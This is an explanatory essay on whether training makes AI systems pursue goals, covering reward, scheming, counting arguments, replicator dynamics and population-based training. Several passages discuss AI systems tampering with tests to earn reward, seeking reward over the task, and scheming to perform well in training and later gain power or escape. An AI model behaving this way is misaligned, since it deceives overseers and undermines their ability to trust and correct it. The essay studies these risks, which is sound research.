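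Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allowed for agents that randomize or see only part of their environment. Oddly, an agent that is optimal for these goals must reveal the environment's probabilities even if every state looks identical. Cifuentes explains that the agent needs its knowledge only for its first move, when it places its bet. Because the goals have no time limit, it can then wander at random until it has happened to try the door often enough. He suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick.

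### Goals that the agent receives

The world-model theorem assumes an agent that already achieves the goals it receives, so it can't show that training produces goal-directed policies. It also doesn't imply that the agent has goals of its own. A satellite navigation system can find a route to any address on its map without having a destination of its own. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, which leaves open whether the agent uses the model to plan, but they cite other researchers' evidence of planning inside some networks.

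The theorem matters more when combined with the argument about learned optimizers. A model that is accurate enough for many goals can, in principle, be used to pursue any other goal in the same environment, including goals that never came up in training. If training also produced a search procedure with an unintended inner objective, that procedure could use the same model, and the lamp-seeking robot would then know the building as well as the robot its developers wanted.

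### Training for long tasks

Developers also have a commercial reason to train for goal-directed behaviour, since customers will pay more for a system that finishes a job than for one that needs help at every step. Richens and colleagues describe a shift in research towards general agents that can carry out long tasks in complex environments.

Long tasks reward the ability to recover from setbacks. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each with a 2% chance of going wrong in an unforeseen way. A system that follows a fixed script finishes about 36% of the time. A system that finds another way after nine out of ten setbacks finishes about 90% of the time. If training rewards finished jobs and the setbacks vary, it directly favours policies that change their approach to reach an outcome. This also weakens DragonGod's doubt about language models, which applies best to models trained only to predict text.

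The commercial argument needs fewer assumptions than the others because it doesn't depend on how the system represents its goals or whether it searches internally. Its conclusion is also more limited, since the customer supplies the goal and a system could pursue each job persistently without having any aim that outlasts the job. What the system learns to pursue also depends on how developers check its work. If a programming task counts as finished when the tests pass, a system can earn the same reward by tampering with the tests as by fixing the program.

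## The case that training produces habits rather than goals

A system that tampers with its tests might have the goal of making the tests pass, or it might just be repeating what worked before. Several writers think that training mostly builds up habits of repeating what worked, though they disagree about how far these habits count as goals.

### What reward does to a policy

Textbooks often describe training by reward as teaching an agent to maximize a reward signal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that this confuses what the algorithm does to the agent with what the agent comes to want. In the simplest algorithms he discusses,

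change in parameters = step size × reward × gradient of ln(probability of the action taken).

The gradient is the direction in which a small change in the parameters most quickly raises the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. Suppose a robot picks up a can with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise drives past. At θ = 0 the probability is 50%. If the robot picks up the can and receives a reward of 1, the gradient is 0.5, so a step size of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. The reward changes θ, but it isn't in the formula the robot uses to choose. If the developers then stopped both the rewards and the updates, the robot would still pick up cans with a probability of 62%.

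Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. He later wrote that this is not true in general, because an update can make an action more likely by weakening a computation that favored a different one. His revised claim is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and shapes the network's computations in the process.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would press its own reward button and leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner argues that real agents don't meet the conditions under which some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will reach a reward-maximizing policy. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents leave many actions untried, and these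 may include pressing the button.

A robot that already cares about clearing rubbish also has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead. This argument assumes that the robot has a goal, so Turner isn't claiming that training produces only habits. He expects systems in early and middle training to consist of many rules of thumb that different situations activate, with no single objective behind them.

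### Five rules for one maze

Training keeps whatever earns the most reward, but Turner argues that this favours wanting reward no more strongly than it favours anything else that goes along with reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects.

Suppose an agent trains in one maze, where the exit is a red door in the outer wall, and earns 1 point for reaching it within the time limit. Its developers then test it in a maze with a different layout. The exit is now a green hatch in the middle of an open room, a red sofa stands in a corner, and the remote control that awards points is near the entrance.

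| Rule inside the agent | Training maze | New maze |
|---|---|---|
| repeat the turns that worked | 1 point | walks into a wall |
| keep your left hand on the wall | 1 point | never crosses the room to the hatch |
| go to the red object | 1 point | stops at the sofa |
| search for a route to the exit | 1 point | reaches the hatch |
| search for the easiest way to get points | 1 point | picks up the remote control |

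We can't tell from the points an agent earns in training which rule it has learned for getting through a maze. Training it on more varied mazes would eliminate some of the possible rules. For instance, an agent that had memorized a sequence of turns would fail once the walls moved. But an agent that seeks points would still behave like one that seeks the exit until it found another way to score.

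In a comment on Turner's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that once a system understands the world well, training should gradually favour choosing whatever will earn reward, because this should outscore trying to complete the task. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied that a system that already cares about the task may avoid the experiences that would change what it cares about. Christiano thought this could preserve that concern only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice.

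When people rate a system's answers, small mismatches between the ratings and the intended task are common. If raters prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know" on one question in fifty, a system that predicts their preferences and answers accordingly will score slightly higher than an honest one. Byrnes accepted that this creates some pressure to answer that way, but argued that other features of training could outweigh it. The strength of this pressure depends largely on how often training rewards something other than doing the task well, and on whether the system can tell when this happens.

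### Searching now or using the results of past search

The rules in the maze also differ in when the route is worked out. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes systems that search for a good action each time they act from systems that have learned to produce good actions without searching. It calls the first direct optimization and the second amortized optimization, because training spreads the computation over many later uses.

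Consider two taxi drivers. One plans every trip, which takes 3 minutes, and always finds a 20-minute route. The other has memorized the best routes for familiar trips and sets off at once, but takes 35 minutes on unfamiliar ones. If a share *u* of trips is unfamiliar, the average times are

planner: 23 minutes

memorizer: 20 + 15*u* minutes.

The memorizer is faster when fewer than a fifth of trips are unfamiliar. An observer who saw only familiar trips would think it was the better navigator, although it might not be able to explain why any of its routes was good.

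A driver who can recognize unfamiliar trips, and plans only those, averages 20 + 3*u* minutes, which is faster than both of the other drivers whenever trips are mixed. Some AI systems combine the two methods similarly. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, searches through possible moves but uses learned estimates of how good a position is, so it doesn't have to search as far. Millidge expects artificial general intelligence to combine both methods, as humans do, because the combination is efficient.

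The distinction matters for safety because search can produce behaviour unlike anything the system has done before. Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with enough computation can depart from its past behaviour without limit. If a new road opens, the planning driver may use it that day, while the memorizer keeps to the old route until someone retrains it.

### Characters learned from text

Language models have a particularly large store of past behaviour to draw on. In pretraining, they learn to predict human text, which includes the words of many people and fictional characters pursuing their own aims. Developers then turn them into assistants in a later stage called post-training.

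In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite evidence from models' behaviour, their internal workings, and how their training generalizes. Anthropic's shorter account, *The persona selection model*, gives the example of the company's model Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. No one had an obvious reason to reward Claude for saying this, but a human character might well say it.

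On this view, developers may reward a few traits and get many others along with them. *LLMs roleplay characters* suggests that most companies want an assistant that is cheerful, helpful and harmless to their public image, and leave the model to infer what kind of person behaves that way. The resulting assistant tends to sound like a customer service representative.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports patterns of activity inside a network that control character traits. This gives the idea some physical basis, because a trait that one pattern can turn up or down is more than an observer's description. But a system whose character came mainly from reward could also have such patterns.

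The character view doesn't exclude goals. A character who wants to finish a job will look for another way when something goes wrong, and a model that simulates this character well will do the same. Similarly, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a model trained on examples of people pursuing goals will produce behaviour we can usefully describe as pursuing similar goals. On both views, the system can behave this way without reward creating a new goal unrelated to the examples.

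### Whether counting goals tells us what training finds

Other researchers worry about that kind of unrelated goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility of a schemer, a system that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer must know that it is in training and care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it.

Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. A system that wants coins will score well, and so will one that wants reward. But a system that wants as many paperclips, staples, or happy people as possible over all of time could also collect coins, if it thinks that good scores will help it get what it wants later. The "strict" counting argument is that, because many more goals seem to lead to high scores through this kind of scheming than without it, training will probably produce a schemer, other things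 being equal.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version. He points out that even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Training might likewise favour one class of system even if few goals belong to it. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, which says that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

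Both versions assume that the system is goal-directed and that scheming would serve its goals. Carlsmith has doubts about the second assumption, partly because training might alter the goal the schemer is trying to protect. He imagines someone who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. They might end up caring more about bricks than about the charity.

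Belrose and Pope argue that we can't infer the probability that training finds a goal from the number of possible goals, because the same reasoning gives a false prediction about ordinary learning. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million problems that involve adding two four-digit numbers. These problems have 19,999 possible answers, so we would expect a function picked at random from all those that get the training problems right to get only about one in 20,000 of the others right. The network learned to solve new problems, although counting predicts that it would fail.

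Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on new data. These networks had parameters close to those that ordinary training finds, so bad solutions were within reach, yet ordinary training does not produce them.

Counts also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random. There is no correct answer unless we know how the line was chosen.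 Similarly, we would have to know how training works before counting goals could give us a probability.

### Whether there is a goal to count

Belrose and Pope also question the assumption that a trained system has a goal separate from its skills, so that training could direct the same skills at coins or paperclips. They cite Millidge's point that this separation is inefficient, because the system has to keep information that might be useful for other goals but doesn't help with its current one. They think that a system learns many responses to particular situations, and that "goal" is our name for a pattern in those responses.

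Even a system that searches for options with a high internal score might not pursue that score broadly. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program in which a language model suggests plans for an operation, a second network estimates each plan's chance of leading to a lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With more suggestions to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason for it to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the second network learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give blackmail an especially good score. The example shows that internal search isn't sufficient for scheming, but a system with a better model of lawsuits could behave differently.

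Carlsmith partly agrees, because he thinks a system's goals will quite likely be "messy", tangled up with its habits and patterns of attention. That would make it harder for training to turn an honest system into a schemer by changing only its goals. But he sets aside whether systems will be goal-directed at all, so his argument doesn't rebut the view that they won't be.

### Replies to the comparison with addition

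In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes argued that they should have counted complete programs, which gives simple rules more weight. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. A rule that needs only 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs follow it. A rule that needs 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 programs follow it. Counted this way, more programs follow a short rule for addition than a long list of memorized answers, so counting no longer leads to the false prediction that networks will memorize.

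Byrnes thinks the worry about goals remains, because specifying that a system should have some goal, and leaving which one to chance, takes fewer bits than specifying helpfulness. Almost any goal then fits the training data if the system can scheme, because it can give the right answers to further that goal. But he accepts that the argument has almost no force for systems that can't plan and deceive, and that the extra computation needed for deception weakens the argument somewhat.

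Another limitation of the addition experiment is that it doesn't rule out schemers. A network that memorizes its training problems fails on new ones, so good results on new problems show that it didn't memorize. But a schemer would also do well on new problems, since it would still be trying to look good. The experiment refutes the general rule that training finds the most numerous kind of solution, but ruling out schemers would require evidence that training disfavours them in particular.

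As some evidence of this kind, Belrose and Pope note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. They put the probability of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the counting argument is far from enough to support so low a figure, and they only sketch their case about what networks tend to learn.

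*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a position between the two. It treats counts as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works. One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities. The author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times because they are useful. We don't yet know whether developers can make friendliness useful in the same way.

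### When tasks become longer and more varied

The case for habits weakens as tasks become more varied, because storing a response for each situation becomes impractical, as it did for the parcel robot when cleaners closed different corridors each day. Longer jobs also make a system more likely to meet something it has no response for, which is why the fixed script in the earlier example failed on most 50-step jobs.

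Varied training could also favour a general interest in reward. Suppose a system trains equally on 1,000 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind earns reward in at most 0.1% of episodes, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in all of them. Turner acknowledges this possibility but adds that training would select just as strongly for doing the tasks themselves. He had not yet analysed reward training that starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it wouldn't have to discover the idea of reward by accident.

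Carlsmith thinks that training a system on long tasks, such as making money for a company over the next year, makes it more likely to care about what happens after training stops rewarding it. He suggests that some valuable work, including AI safety research, may not require such training.

Those who think training produces stored responses can answer that an unfamiliar task may consist of familiar steps. A programmer who always reads the error message when something fails can deal with many errors they have never seen. A language model might also learn the habit of writing down several options and comparing them. It would then be carrying out a search, even though each word it wrote was a learned response. This answer keeps the idea that training produces habits, but it counts as habit much of what people meant by pursuing a goal.

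The views still imply different things about how systems will change as developers train them on more long and varied jobs:

| View | Unfamiliar jobs | Cases where reward and the intended task come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces a general aim | the system finds new means to the same end, and does almost as well as on familiar jobs | the system increasingly pursues its own aim, which may be reward |
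| Training stores responses | the system fails wherever no stored response fits, with no common aim behind its failures | the system repeats what earned reward in similar cases, but doesn't seek reward for its own sake |
| Training selects a character | the system does what its character would plausibly do | rewarding bad behaviour brings out a character that behaves badly elsewhere too |
| Training produces a mixture | the system responds quickly to familiar parts and searches when it recognizes something new | the outcome depends on whether search or a stored response is in control |

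The character view is the hardest to extend to future systems because it assumes that post-training makes fairly modest changes to what a model learned from text. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues leave open whether their account will still apply as post-training grows.

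## Whether a learning rule acts like natural selection

The theorems about selection apply directly to training only if a learning algorithm changes the probabilities of a system's actions in the same way that selection changes the shares of strategies. Some algorithms do exactly this. Policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train reasoning models, follow a slightly different equation, and the difference affects which behaviour spreads.

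### Three routes to the same equation

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, started from a model of learning that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s. In a simple version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After choosing an action and receiving a payoff *u*, the learner moves that action's probability a fraction η*u* of the way towards 1 and shrinks the other probabilities to make room. Action *i*, with probability *p*ᵢ, therefore gains η*u*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) when the learner chooses it and loses η*u*ⱼ*p*ᵢ when the learner chooses *j*. Averaging over the possible choices gives

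expected change in *p*ᵢ = η*p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − average payoff).

This is the replicator equation, with one learner's probabilities in place of a population's shares. When η is very small, random variation averages out and the learner closely follows the replicator path over any fixed length of time.

With larger steps, luck can decide the outcome. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.9, the learner starts out equally likely to choose either, and η is 0.5. Because both rewards are positive, choosing either action makes the learner more likely to choose it again. The learner has about a 25% chance of never trying the better action.

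Exponential weights also lead to the replicator equation. In continuous time, each strategy's share is proportional to e^S, where S is its total payoff so far. The logarithm of the share is then S minus a term common to all strategies. S grows at the rate of the strategy's payoff and the common term grows at the rate of the average payoff, so the share's per-capita growth rate is the strategy's payoff minus the average.

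Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007), in *Time Average Replicator and Best Reply Dynamics*, used this form to describe how a population behaves even if it never settles. Its mix of strategies gets closer and closer to a best reply to the average of past payoffs. Its total payoff never falls more than a fixed amount behind that of any single strategy, however payoffs change. If three strategies start with equal shares, that amount is ln 3, or about 1.1.

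The last route starts from policy gradient. A softmax policy gives each action a score θᵢ and chooses it with probability e^θᵢ ÷ Σ e^θⱼ. Policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on expected reward:

rate of change of θᵢ = *p*ᵢ(payoff of *i* − average payoff).

The factor *p*ᵢ appears because changing the score of a rare action hardly affects expected reward. Natural policy gradient measures step size by the change in probabilities instead of scores, which cancels *p*ᵢ. The scores then accumulate payoffs as in exponential weights, so the probabilities follow the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives this derivation and describes ordinary policy gradient as a "warped" replicator equation.

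### Exponential weights with a fixed step

In discrete rounds, exponential weights add η times each strategy's payoff to the logarithm of its share, then subtract the same rescaling term from every log share. Suppose a mixture earns at least δ more than strategy *j* against every population. As in the continuous-time proof, W is the average log share of the strategies, weighted by their proportions in the mixture, minus the log share of *j*. The rescaling term cancels, so W rises by at least ηδ each round. After *T* rounds, the share of *j* is at most a constant times e^(−ηδT).

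The derivation involves no approximation, so it works for any fixed step size. In Dekel and Scotchmer's game, the even mix beats D by at least 1/60. With η = 1, the ratio of D's share to the geometric mean of the other three shares therefore falls by at least half every 42 rounds.

This guarantee requires the learner to know what every action would have earned, including those it didn't take. A learner that sees only the payoff of its chosen action can estimate the rest by dividing that payoff by the action's probability. A payoff of 1 from an action with a 1% probability then counts as 100. The estimates are right on average but very noisy. As Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, the factor *p*ᵢ in ordinary policy gradient cancels this division. This makes its updates steadier, but they favour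 actions that are already common.

### When the second-best action grows fastest

Suppose a softmax policy chooses among three actions with fixed payoffs. The average payoff is 0.455.

| Payoff | Probability | Growth rate, replicator | Growth rate, softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.445 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.455 | −0.21 |

Both columns show per-capita rates. Under the replicator equation, the best action grows fastest. Under policy gradient, the second-best action grows more than four times as fast as the best one because it is nine times as common.

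If payoffs stay fixed, the best action still wins eventually, but this can take a very long time if it starts out rare. With two actions whose payoffs are 1 and 0.9, the better one reaches 50% under the replicator equation in 46 units of time from a start of 1%, and in 69 from a start of 0.1%. Under policy gradient, it takes about 540 units from 1% and about 5,060 from 0.1%. Starting ten times rarer therefore takes 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation and more than nine times as long under policy gradient.

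The delay does more harm when payoffs change. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, had a learner play matching pennies, where it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent, with a third action added that always lost. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switched, policy gradient had made tails so unlikely that the learner was very slow to start playing it. Policy gradient's shortfall compared with always playing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of exponential weights stayed constant.

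Mertikopoulos and Viossat proved that dominated strategies can survive when imitation favors common strategies, but their theorem doesn't cover softmax policy gradient. The matching-pennies result shows slow adaptation, which is a weaker finding than the permanent survival of dominated strategies.

Policy gradient also favours the more common of two equally good actions. Suppose two actions with probabilities of 30% and 10% each earn a reward of 1, and all other actions earn 0. Selection would keep the ratio between the two at three to one. Under policy gradient, the first action's per-capita growth rate is higher by 0.12, so the ratio grows.

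Rules that both move towards higher payoffs can even end at different equilibria from the same start. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compared the replicator equation with the best-response dynamic in a family of games that includes this one:

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
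| Action 2 | −998 | 2 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the actions start with equal shares, people who switch to the best reply all choose action 3 at first. Once action 1 has fallen below 0.2%, action 2 becomes the best reply and takes over. Under the replicator equation, action 2 almost vanishes while action 1 is still common, and action 1 then takes over. Golman and Page proved that making the payoffs more extreme can make the two rules lead to different outcomes from almost every starting point.

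### Whether training finds new behaviour or reweights old behaviour

Under the replicator equation, a strategy absent from the starting population never appears. If reinforcement learning works the same way, it can only make a model's existing behaviours more or less common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is correct.

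They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@*k* for large *k*.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

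Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems that the original model solved in one test set and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. In a check of only two problems, the original model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers. When a model instead learned from a stronger model's written solutions, pass@*k* rose at every *k*.

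A softmax policy gives every possible text some probability, so the comparison with an absent strategy is not exact. The practical limit is how often training samples a solution. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that limited sampling can shrink the range of outputs seen in training. If a solution has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, training that makes eight attempts at the problem in each of 20 passes has about a 0.016% chance of sampling it at least once.

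### Later results on reasoning models

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it gains new abilities, if it loses more old solutions than it gains new ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model. Early in training, it solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it later stopped solving a larger number. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average pass@1 on two difficult tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

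The explanation is that training includes problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training can barely raise pass@256 on that problem. But it can concentrate probability on the most common correct solution, much as policy gradient widened the ratio between two equally good actions. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests.

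These updates contained no successful solution to copy. Each wrong attempt scored −1, so training made it less likely and moved probability to all other outputs. Many training methods instead score each attempt against the average for its group, which gives no signal when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding solutions from a teacher model to a small number of problems near the limit of what the learner could solve, then returning to reinforcement learning. The cycle was repeated three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the original models' average, while standard training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions are like newcomers to a population, so this result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' account.

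Other researchers report that reinforcement learning itself can expand the range of problems a model solves. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes ProRL, a method that trains models for longer. The resulting models solve some difficult programming problems and unfamiliar tasks that were previously out of reach, although progress stalls on others. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained in stages learned to solve every problem in an artificial family designed to require new strategies.

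*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how reweighting could produce something new. Suppose a solution has four steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time, so it completes the whole solution once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the chance of completing the solution rises to about 66%, even if the model never saw the complete solution during training.

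None of these tests can prove that a solution was absent beforehand. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so a newly "solvable" problem may be one that it could already solve occasionally. Selecting among existing variations can still produce something new, as evolution does when it builds complex organs by repeatedly favouring small variations. The evidence supports a limit on short training runs, at least for models of the sizes tested, much better than it supports a permanent limit on reinforcement learning. It also suggests that short runs mostly select among characters and habits that a model learned from text.

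### One network with shared parameters

The four-step example works because practice on one problem changes parameters that the network also uses for others. The replicator equation leaves this effect out, because in a population a strategy spreads only through its own payoff.

Shared parameters can make a worse action spread. Suppose a robot meets two junctions equally often. Turning left earns 1 at the first and nothing at the second, while turning right earns nothing at the first and 0.5 at the second. If the robot can't tell the junctions apart, one parameter sets its chance of turning left at both, and training pushes it to turn left everywhere, even though turning left always earns less at the second junction. Exponential weights would eliminate left turns at the second junction if the robot had separate probabilities for each junction. The elimination theorem therefore applies to whatever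 training can adjust separately, which may be a whole policy instead of a single action.

Training usually changes a single network, so the population shares in the replicator equation correspond to the probabilities of that network's actions, not to rival goals with their own copies and offspring. A varied population might keep a few members with a different goal, but a network that develops one goal early won't necessarily retain an alternative.

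A further difference is that mutations are random, while a gradient points towards improvement. This difference matters less when mutations are very small. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam et al., 2021) examines a process that makes small random changes to a network's parameters and accepts or rejects each according to its effect on the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. The paper proves that, for very small changes, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, which disappears when averaged over many runs.

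This is because changes along the gradient affect the loss, while sideways changes are equally likely in either direction and cancel out. The process is still slow because the mutations are random. In a network with a million parameters, a random change typically has only about a thousandth of its length along the gradient. The proof also covers only a single network with tiny mutations, so it doesn't show that training is equivalent to evolution in a breeding population.

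### Human evolution as a precedent

People who worry about unintended goals often point out that natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, yet it produced humans who use contraception and care about many things besides descendants. They argue that training might likewise produce systems whose goals differ from what it rewards.

Quintin Pope (2023) disputed this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The sharp left turn is the hypothesis that an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour will not. Pope mainly objects that evolution and training act on different things. Evolution shaped a genome, which builds a brain with a learning process and a reward system. Each person then acquires particular values through experience. Training adjusts a network's behaviour directly, so its closest human counterpart is learning within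 a lifetime.

On this view, much of the apparent gap between training and outcome disappears. People who love ice cream have usually eaten it and found it rewarding, so they learned to like something that their learning process rewarded. A person born today also learns in the modern environment from the start, which is more like a new training run on different data than like training a model in the ancestral environment and then deploying it in the modern one.

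Pope also attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture. For most of evolutionary history, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let learning accumulate over generations, which sped up progress enormously without any comparable change in the genome. AI developers already train systems on accumulated human knowledge, so he sees no similar untapped source of sudden gains.

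The difference between evolution and lifetime learning is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a small-scale experiment in AI training. A parent who wants to look after their children may refuse a drug that would stimulate their reward system more than anything else. Reward helped shape the parent's values, but the parent doesn't aim to maximize it. This fits Turner's account of reward, but it is only partly reassuring because it leaves open whether training would produce the values a developer intended.

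Pope's distinction would also weaken if AI systems kept learning a great deal after training. Training would then resemble evolution, because it would shape a learner whose later experience shaped its aims. How close the resemblance was would depend on how much the system learned without supervision and whether developers kept correcting it.

The human case still refutes the general claim that strong selection for an outcome always produces a creature that wants that outcome. But we can't infer from one case how often training would have the same result. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have given them a desire for it. A language model's training data describes what its developers want, which makes it easier for training to produce the intended goal. However, the data also describes rewards and how graders award them.

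## Whether groups of trained models evolve like biological populations

Most training changes one network step by step, but developers sometimes train many networks side by side, or publish models that other people copy and modify. Such a group of models can evolve in the biological sense if some are copied more than others.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: the members of a population differ (variation), some kinds leave more descendants than others (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how many descendants they leave (heredity). A population evolves as long as all three hold.

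None of the conditions requires genes or a struggle over food. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which bare strands of RNA evolved. When a chemical that slows copying was present, a mutant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original grows about 40,000-fold in an hour.

The heredity condition requires fitness itself to be heritable. In the earlier example of a gene with two versions, the offspring of all three genotypes have the same average fitness once the gene frequencies settle. Fitness is then no longer heritable, so selection stops changing the population.

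Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that the survivors optimize. Dekel and Scotchmer's population meets them, and a never-fittest strategy survives there. What evolves depends on what copies inherit and on what determines how many copies each member leaves. Both differ a great deal among groups of AI systems:

| Group | What a copy inherits | What determines the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
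| Networks in population-based training | parameters and training settings | a score that the developers choose |
| Players in a self-play league | parameters | mainly the league's own rules for saving players |
| Published models | parameters, which someone then trains further | which models other developers want to build on |
| Language-model agents | prompts or written strategies | success in a game or market |
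| Commercial AI products | designs and training methods | the choices of developers and customers |

### Copying the best networks during training

Before training a network, developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, adjusted these settings during training by selecting among networks. One version of their method works as follows:

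1. Start a population of networks, each with its own random parameters and settings.
2. Train each network by gradient descent for a while, then score it.
3. If a network ranks in the bottom 20%, replace its parameters and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, and continue training.

In a population of 40, each of the bottom eight networks copies one of the top eight. A copied learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0012 or 0.0008.

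Jaderberg and colleagues compared this with training the same number of networks on random settings without copying. Average performance on 15 three-dimensional game levels was 93% of the human level without copying and 106% with it. On four Atari games, it rose from 147% to 181%, but on six small StarCraft II tasks it rose only from 36% to 39%. Populations of 20 to 40 networks were enough for consistent gains, but results were less reliable with ten or fewer.

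A small example shows why copying helps. Two networks each have two parameters, *x* and *y*, both starting at 0.9, and each network's score is 1.2 − (*x*² + *y*²). The first network's settings let it improve only *x*, and the second's only *y*. Alone, each gets stuck at a score of about 0.39. If the weaker network regularly copies the stronger one's parameters and slightly changes its direction of improvement, the networks reach the maximum of 1.2, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

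Population-based training meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but unlike in biological evolution, a copy inherits everything its parent has learned. Random mutation changes only the training settings, while gradient descent makes most of the changes to the parameters. Each network usually trains alone, so its payoffs are fixed, unlike those of the strategies in the earlier games.

Selection can still favour the wrong network, because it acts on current scores. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training. A network that lowers its rate early may score better for a while and replace one that would have finished ahead. This doesn't always happen. In a translation task, Jaderberg and colleagues' method slightly beat a carefully tuned schedule, scoring 22.65 against 22.30 on a standard measure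 of translation quality.

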